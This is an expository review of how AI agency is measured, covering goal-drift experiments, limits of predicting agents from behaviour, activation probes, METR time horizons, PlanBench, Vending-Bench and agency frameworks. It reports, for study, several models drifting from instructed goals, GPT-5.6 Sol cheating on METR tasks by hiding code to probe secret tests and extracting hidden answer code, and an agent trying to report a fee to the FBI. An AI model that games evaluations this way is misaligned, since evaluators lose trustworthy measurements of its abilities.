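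Arike and colleagues tested four models with a simple statement of the goal. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, so a lack of ability does not explain the drift well. Telling the agents to completely ignore the competing goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

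In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a means to cutting emissions, notice when the fund reached a certain size, and then switch to cutting emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All the agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that conflicted with the goal.

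Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with an equally long text that repeated a single token, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the original instruction probably did not cause the drift. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. They think agents tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their earlier behaviour, but they call this evidence only suggestive. The drift score in this test also mixes goal-directedness with ability, because an agent that starts to produce random strings can't trade, and the score counts that as maximum drift although the agent has not adopted another goal.

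In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

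When the newer models took over after a long temporary phase, most identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, partly because the same models had recovered completely in other settings. But elsewhere they describe models that know the correct goal as "seemingly incapable of pursuing it effectively", which sounds like a lack of ability. An evaluator could test for this by giving a model the inherited portfolio without the history and asking it to sell the unsuitable stocks. If it succeeded, its failure with the history would be better evidence of drift.

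Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to the goal when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks already in the portfolio, but returned consistently when the prompt did.

Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where agents had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but faced pressure to put the most seriously ill first. Most models recovered much better from an inherited history there than in the trading simulation. This could reflect ability, since sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the researchers also mention the models' own values as a possible cause. A drift score from one simulation is therefore weak evidence about how long an agent would keep its goal elsewhere.

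### What behaviour leaves open

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's past behaviour often doesn't determine what it will do in a new situation. The main results assume the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent always takes the action it expects to be best. They also assume the agent's expectations are correct in the situations observed so far. Even then, the agent's *world model*, its implicit account of what causes what, can remain unknown.

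Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients from five equally common groups. In the original data, two groups have one level of blood pressure and three have another. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the level of the first two groups. The data don't show how the other three groups would respond to either treatment at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit every observation so far but lead to opposite choices.

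| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients observed so far | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with either model would have acted the same way until now. The observer could rule out treatment A only if B were better in every world model that fits the data, but here B could be as much as 40 percentage points worse.

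Predicting the agent's behaviour is easier if the new condition was already common in the original data, or if the observer has also seen the agent in experiments that changed some of the same variables. It is much harder if something has changed and nobody knows how. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case the observer can't rule out any action, no matter how much behaviour they have recorded.

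Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. Suppose the agent pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the observed outcome is good. The guaranteed limit on B's advantage then falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's notion of health relates to the observed outcome, they can't infer any limit from behaviour.

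These theorems limit what a goal-directedness score can predict beyond the tasks on which researchers measured it, though they don't undermine the score for those tasks. A model could use all of its abilities in Blocksworld and still do something unexpected in a warehouse because it has mistaken beliefs about warehouses. Testing the model in more settings would help, but nobody can test every setting in advance, and some would be dangerous to test.

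Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem, which is that the observer may not know how to describe the goal. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any food. Similarly, a model's goal in Blocksworld could be to build the tallest tower or a reasonably tall one without much work. It can also be unclear what counts as achieving a goal. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with legal ownership of it. The trading simulation avoids such questions by sorting every stock into one of two groups, which makes the scores easy to calculate but leaves out the compromises a real fund manager would have to make.

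They also object that some behavioural definitions confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. It cannot move, so it behaves just like a stone with no goal. They accept that taking ability into account, as the Blocksworld researchers do, could help with such cases. But the Blocksworld formula leaves the stone's score undefined, because the stone can do no better than chance and the formula then divides zero by zero. For a model that can do only slightly better than chance, the denominator is close to zero, so a small error in the estimate of ability can change the score enormously.

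Goal-directedness is also hard to separate from ability when agents interact. In Rajcic and Søgaard's example, two mice compete for cheese, and one may see the other walk away from it. The other mouse could be bluffing or could have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which is true. None of the language-model experiments above includes a second agent that responds to the first. In Menon and colleagues' takeover experiments, GPT-4o mini contributes only a fixed record.

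### Reading a model's activations

If behaviour can't show what a model believes, evidence from inside the model might help. In their experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, the grid-world researchers used *probes*, small classifiers that they trained to predict some fact from the model's *activations*, the numbers that it computes as it processes text. They read the activations just before the model began to reason about its next move and again just after it had finished. (Other researchers have looked for evidence of plans inside models too.)

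The researchers used probes to reconstruct the map by predicting whether each square contained the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. Before the model reasoned, a probe with a hidden layer got about 75% of squares right, while a simpler linear probe got about 39%. The better probe labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal or the model's position, but the most likely square for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. After the model reasoned, accuracy across the whole map fell to about 60%.

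The researchers used these maps to check whether mistaken beliefs about the grid explained the model's wrong moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness, two causes that can't be told apart from behaviour alone.

But the figure probably overstates how many mistakes the maps explain. There are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal, so a random error would often be optimal on a slightly wrong map. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves less well overall, with about 82.5% of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real grid. When the researchers considered several likely positions for the model and the goal instead of one, the decoded maps did better than the real grid,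 but this also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

A second probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not work out later moves from its own earlier predictions. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning gave better results, with the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the wider map and longer route and towards the next move.

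Random guessing would get five moves right only about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat because routes through a grid often repeat the same move, so a probe could learn common sequences without finding a plan. The researchers also worried that the probe itself might be solving the maze. If it were, a larger probe should have done better, but a four-layer probe did not consistently beat a two-layer one.

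Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that evidence of this kind can identify goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B may be useless on another model. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed towards cheese without representing cheese. They cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

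In the grid world, a representation of the goal is also weak evidence that the model is pursuing it. The prompt contains the map, so the model might encode the location of the goal square whatever it intended to do. A better test would keep the map the same, instruct the model to avoid that square, and check whether the decoded plan changed. Decoding the map also doesn't answer Bellot and colleagues' question, because it doesn't show what the model would expect if the rules changed. Researchers would have to recover the model's beliefs about cause and effect to learn that.

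Even accurate decoding shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The grid-world researchers inserted activations from a version of the grid in which the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the model's answer. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model may use copies of the information elsewhere, or the information decoded there may not affect its choice of moves.

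## Long-term planning and the length of tasks a system can finish

Chan and colleagues write that a system can show long-term planning by making decisions that depend on one another, by predicting far ahead, or both. A chess program that searches through possible continuations does both. A program that plays a memorised opening makes moves that depend on one another without predicting anything.

Decisions can depend on the past or the future. A coding agent needs memory to skip a repair because it tried the same one an hour ago, and it needs some expectation of what it will do next to keep an old function because a later step will use it. Most people would call only the decision to keep the function planning, but the definition covers both.

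Researchers can measure long-range prediction on its own by collecting a system's forecasts and checking how fast their accuracy falls as they reach further into the future. But a system can forecast accurately without using its forecasts to choose actions, and that use matters most for agency.

### The discount factor

In reinforcement learning, designers set how much the future counts with a *discount factor*, γ, usually a number between 0 and 1. The system learns to maximise

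G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this equals 100, the same as 100 steps of undiscounted reward, so researchers say that the system has an *effective horizon* of 100 steps. With γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps.

Suppose a system can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 3 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.10, so the system should wait. With γ = 0.98, which gives an effective horizon of 50 steps, the later reward is worth about 0.40, so the system should take the 1. Rewards at or beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value.

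The discount factor fits Chan and colleagues' wording, because they ask what a system is "designed/trained" to do, but it is a poor guide to how a finished system behaves. A step might last a millisecond or a day, and a system trained with a high γ may still learn a simple reflex if the reflex earns enough reward. The formula is also not useful for many language models. They first learn to predict the next token, with no reward to discount, and developers who then apply reinforcement learning often set γ to 1. The effective horizon is then infinite in theory, but in practice it is limited by the length of the training tasks.

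### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures finished systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that software can score automatically. The version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
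2. Pay skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as a two-hour task.
3. Put the model in a scaffold and run it on each task six times.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the time at which it crosses 80%. These are the 50% and 80% *time horizons*.

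Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in METR's original method as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The model's general ability sets α. The slope β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The turn lengths that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code, by contrast, measure working time. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can replace someone for two hours of an ordinary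 working day.

METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. Its example of a task that takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This distinction connects the time horizon to the part of Chan and colleagues' definition that concerns dependent decisions.

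### The arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.5

On its original suite of 170 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which together determine the whole curve.

From 27 to 289 minutes, the task length doubles log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 times. Over the same range, the log-odds of success fall from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386 to 0. The slope is therefore

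β = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405,

so each doubling of the task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A two-hour task is log₂(289/120) ≈ 1.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Its log-odds are 0.405 × 1.27 ≈ 0.51, which corresponds to a success rate of about 63%.

The 63% is an average over many different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs a particular two-hour task done would therefore learn more from trying the agent on a similar task than from the average.

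The estimate of 289 minutes is also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 2 to 21 hours). With more long tasks in the suite, the estimate rose to 320 minutes and the interval narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes.

### A constant rate of failure

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of why agents fail at long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of (human) task time. Its chance of success then halves over each fixed interval, as the number of radioactive atoms does:

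p = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon follows directly, because 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 when

t = T × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32T.

This was close to the data when Ord wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio has been lower for some later models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, cites METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.5, the horizons are 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

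The table compares the curve that METR's two values imply for Claude Opus 4.5 with the curve that a constant failure rate would give for the same 50% horizon.

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 75% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

The logistic curve predicts more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones than the constant-rate model does. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 1 hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the others. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 44 minutes and to 50% at about 4 hours 54 minutes. The ratio of the first time to the second is 0.15, even though Ord's model holds exactly for each task.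 GPT-5's record of always succeeding on some tasks and always failing on others fits this explanation.

The low ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 may also be partly noise. The ratio depends only on the slope β, which METR's original method estimates separately for each model. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a method that gives all models the same slope, and therefore the same ratio. The shared-slope method predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. So the apparent drop from 0.25 to 0.09 is weak evidence that newer models fail differently from older ones. Recording when each run goes irrecoverably wrong would test Ord's model more directly.

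### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's scale assumes tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. Soon after METR published its first results in 2025, *The latest AI scaling graph* called the benchmark's premise flawed but praised the quality of its tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted a flexible curve, shared by all the systems, instead of requiring difficulty to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range, which supports METR. But it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for the systems than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both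 are tenfold increases.

This affects the 80% horizons in particular. If a system's success rate stays close to 80% for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a small change in its results can shift its 80% horizon by many minutes. The 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) and GPT-5 (25 minutes) are both near the upper end of that range.

The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. The problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. METR describes them as professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended highly ranked universities. METR thinks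 its times are probably longer than experts who already know the project would need.

Errors of this kind would affect the trend less than the individual values, as long as they changed short and long task times by the same factor. If every human time were recorded as twice its true value, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still grow at the same rate. On the original suite, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025.

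The rate depends on the choice of tasks, however. When METR revised its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The scaffold also affects the measured horizon. With the tasks unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in METR's old testing software and 164 minutes in the new one, though the uncertainty in both values is larger than the difference.

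### Near the top of the scale

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes, and recent models fail few of METR's tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure longer horizons.

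Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts behaviour as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs with cheating.

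The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a model's 50% horizon. Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length 100 times. It succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those runs. The 50% horizon could therefore be below, above or exactly at that length. Counting the cheating runs as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

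METR has since turned to other tasks. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it used five difficult ones, including a contrived competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where software could check the answer, but they were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

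### Horizons on real work

Some AI companies now measure how often agents complete tasks from the companies' own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By comparison, a model that completes half of METR's 16-hour tasks, and whose success rate falls with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's, would complete about 73% of METR's three-hour tasks.

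*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, it calculates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes for work at OpenAI. It estimates that the horizons expected from METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Those expected horizons are extrapolated from another index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The hours may not be comparable either. A researcher who knows the company's code can probably do more in an hour than a contractor who has never seen it, and METR has estimated that the difference could be as large as tenfold. Even that would explain only part of the gap. The rest is presumably because the work is messier than METR's tasks, which is consistent with METR's finding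 that agents do worse on messy tasks.

OpenAI's figures also vary with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Monitoring can last for hours and consist mainly of responding to whatever happens. A single time horizon for "research" would hide these differences.

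### Long tasks without long plans

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not show how far ahead a system plans, because an agent can finish a long task by reacting to each problem as it appears. For example, a coding agent can run the tests, fix the first error and repeat until no errors remain. It might take hundreds of steps this way without considering more than the next one.

Suppose a task has 20 stages and an agent completes each stage with probability 0.7 on any attempt. If it has one attempt per stage, its chance of finishing the task is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. If it can detect failed attempts and make up to five attempts per stage, its chance of passing a given stage is 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998, and its chance of finishing all 20 is about 95%. This improvement comes from detecting failures and retrying, and requires no planning.

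Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. None involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are "punishing". Looking ahead would help most in the conditions these tasks mostly lack, since an agent has to consider what it will need later if it can spend its budget only once, and has to foresee any mistake it can't undo. A high horizon on forgiving tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent can persist and correct itself, but weaker evidence that it plans.

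A task's author can also do much of the planning. In one of METR's published examples, a programmer has to match payments made in different currencies and time zones. Experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to *The latest AI scaling graph*, and the specification is 3,000 words long. An agent that worked through the specification one rule at a time would be partly following the author's plan.

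Planning can still help on METR's tasks. Debugging goes faster when an agent can predict which change will break something else, and an agent that only reacts may run out of tokens. But to distinguish planning from persistence, researchers need tasks that can't be solved by reacting alone, or evidence from inside the model.

### PlanBench

A test can prevent an agent from reacting by requiring the whole plan before anything happens, as *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2022) does. In its best-known test, a model reads the starting positions of some blocks, the rules for moving them and the desired final arrangement, then must write out every move in order. A program checks whether the sequence is legal and reaches the goal. The model never sees the result of a move, so it can succeed only if it keeps track of how each move changes the situation.

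The benchmark also includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. The underlying problem is identical, so a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. A model that does much worse on the disguised version is probably relying on familiar text about stacking blocks.

Early language models did badly on both. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves.

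Later models improved further. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested language models on harder problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered every language model's score, but by less than in earlier studies. The claim that language models can't plan was reasonable in 2022, but it does not fit these results.

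Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and they may be planning or only trying moves until something works. The distinction matters less on PlanBench than it does for an agent in the world, because a model that tries a move in its reasoning, notices that it leads nowhere and takes it back has predicted a consequence before acting. Many planning programs work the same way. PlanBench does not test planning under uncertainty, since the model knows all the rules and nothing unexpected happens. A plan for a software project has to work despite a great deal of missing information.

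### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson tested something closer to ordinary work in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The hard part is keeping these decisions consistent over a long run, since each is easy on its own. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has tools for storing notes.

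Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth at the end, about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended below the $500 it started with, and every model had runs that went wrong. Typically, an agent assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, tried to stock the machine, failed and misinterpreted why. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed. When it was still charged the daily fee, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

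Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so forgetting is unlikely to explain most of them. A better explanation is that the agents failed to recover from a small mistake, since those that collapsed had often run the business competently for weeks.

Models have become much steadier since then. On a revised version of the test, which lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in early 2026.

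*Vending-Bench* is a better test of coherence than of planning. An agent could do fairly well with a fixed rule such as "when fewer than 10 cans remain, order 30". An agent following this rule doesn't need to consider delivery times, because whoever chose the numbers already did. To test for planning, a researcher could tell the agent that a supplier will close in 60 days, or that demand will triple during a festival, and check whether it prepares in advance, since an agent that only reacts would run out of stock.

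### Plans inside a model

A system that plans should represent something about a later step before reaching it, and that representation should affect its actions in the meantime. In the grid-world experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, probes could partly predict the model's later moves, but altering a single layer from which probes had decoded the map did not change the model's choices.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found stronger evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". It could have done this by writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

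The researchers found internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The chosen word therefore influenced the words before it, as one would expect if the model were planning. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan its rhymes.

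This shows that a language model can choose an endpoint in advance and work towards it, even though training on text rewards it for predicting the next token, with no discount factor to give weight to the end of the line. The plan covered fewer than ten words, so it provides no evidence about plans for tasks that take hours.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a longer kind of plan in a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle impossible. Unlike many of METR's tasks, Sokoban is hard to solve by reacting without looking ahead. The designers had not given the network a search procedure or a model of the game's rules.

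The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together these predictions formed a map of the route the network was going to follow, which changed as the network processed a position. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced routes that did not work. Its plans improved when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

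Bush and colleagues edited these maps to find out whether the network used them. They chose puzzles with a short route and a longer one, then altered the network's internal activity to represent the longer route. The network usually followed it. This is better evidence of planning than a high score at Sokoban, because a player could in principle get the same score with a large collection of learned reflexes.

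Applying the method to a language-model agent would be much harder. Sokoban has a small board, and the researchers knew in advance which facts a plan would have to contain. Nobody has a list of such facts for a software project. Part of an agent's plan may also be outside the model, in a to-do list that the scaffold stores between steps. This list is easier to test, since a researcher can read it, reorder it or delete an item, and see whether the agent's work changes to match.

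## How the four properties combine

Chan and colleagues write that a system has more agency the more of the four properties it has, "particularly in combination". In other words, each property tends to add some agency by itself, and it adds more in a system that already has the others. They give no formula, so their account does not settle whether a system with three high values and one low one has more agency than a system with four moderate values.

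A made-up example shows how underspecification and directness might reinforce each other. Suppose a company lets an agent choose how to repair its software, and in 10% of cases the agent chooses a method the company would reject. A reviewer catches 90% of these, so 1% of repairs use an unwanted method. If the company instead specifies the method in detail, the agent might use an unwanted one in only 1% of cases, or 0.1% after review. Removing the reviewer makes the agent's impact more direct. This adds 9 percentage points of unwanted repairs when the agent chooses its own method, but only 0.9 points when the company specifies it.

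### Systems with only some of the properties

The table gives rough values for four kinds of system. They are judgements based on how such systems usually work, not measurements.

| System | Underspecification | Directness | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding robot that repeats a programmed path | Very low | High | Low | Very low |
| Chess engine that displays its moves | High within chess | Very low | High | High within a game |
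| Recommender trained on long-term engagement | Moderate | High on the screen, low beyond it | High | Moderate |
| Coding agent with full permissions | High | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Nobody approves each of the robot's welds, but an engineer has already chosen every movement. If someone moves the metal panels, a robot without sensors will keep welding where they used to be. With a camera and the instruction to join the panels, it could choose where to weld. Its directness would stay the same, but its actions would carry out its own choices instead of the engineer's.

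Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish agentic systems from automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions without human intervention, for example in courts or public services. They focus on systems that receive a task but no low-level instructions and make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods. A program that rejects benefit claims by a fixed rule has very little agency, although it can do serious harm.

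The chess engine's profile is the opposite of the robot's. It works out its own moves and looks far ahead, but a person has to play them. Connecting it to an online account would make its impact direct, but it could still affect only games of chess. A system can therefore rate high on all four properties and still affect little if it can do only one kind of thing, which is why some other lists include generality.

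In the recommender, planning changes which actions serve the goal. Suppose one video gets 1 click now and has no later effect. Another gets 0.8 clicks on average but makes the user's tastes more predictable, which adds 0.1 clicks in each of the next 30 sessions, for a total of 0.8 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.8 clicks. A recommender trained only on the next click should choose the first video, while one trained on total clicks should choose the second. Changing users' tastes now serves the recommender's goal, although it has no new tools or permissions.

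The coding agent has all four properties to a considerable degree. It can misread a vague request, build on the mistake for hours and put the result into use before anyone checks it. Detailed instructions, an approval step or a shorter task would each give a person more control. Making the agent less goal-directed, so that it keeps wandering off its task, may make it worse at pursuing a mistaken goal but wouldn't make it easier to control.

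### Dung's agency profiles

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, does not assume that one can always say which of two systems has more agency. He describes each system by its values on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them when something disturbs it.
- Autonomy is the degree to which it functions without anyone deliberately intervening. High autonomy also requires it to rely more on learning and less on built-in knowledge.
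- Efficacy is the degree to which its goal-directed behaviour affects the world without someone else's mediation.
- Planning is close to Chan and colleagues' long-term planning, but the system must have learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons is enough for this.

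Dung's list does not include underspecification as a separate property. In his account, autonomy depends partly on who starts the activity. He points out that ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends it a prompt, whereas a video game character keeps acting without one. By this standard, a coding agent that waits for a request and then works alone for a long time would still seem to lack even minimal autonomy.

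Dung also treats goal-directedness as a precondition for the other dimensions. He argues that real independence requires goals of one's own, so he gives a robot that moves entirely at random a value of zero on every dimension, even though it needs no help to move or to knock things over. Chan and colleagues set no such precondition, so on their account the robot could still have high directness.

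According to Dung, system A has more agency than system B if A is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A is higher on some dimensions and B on others, the two can't be ranked overall. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates four systems from 0 to 5 on its own list of dimensions, and one can apply Dung's rule to those ratings.

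| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

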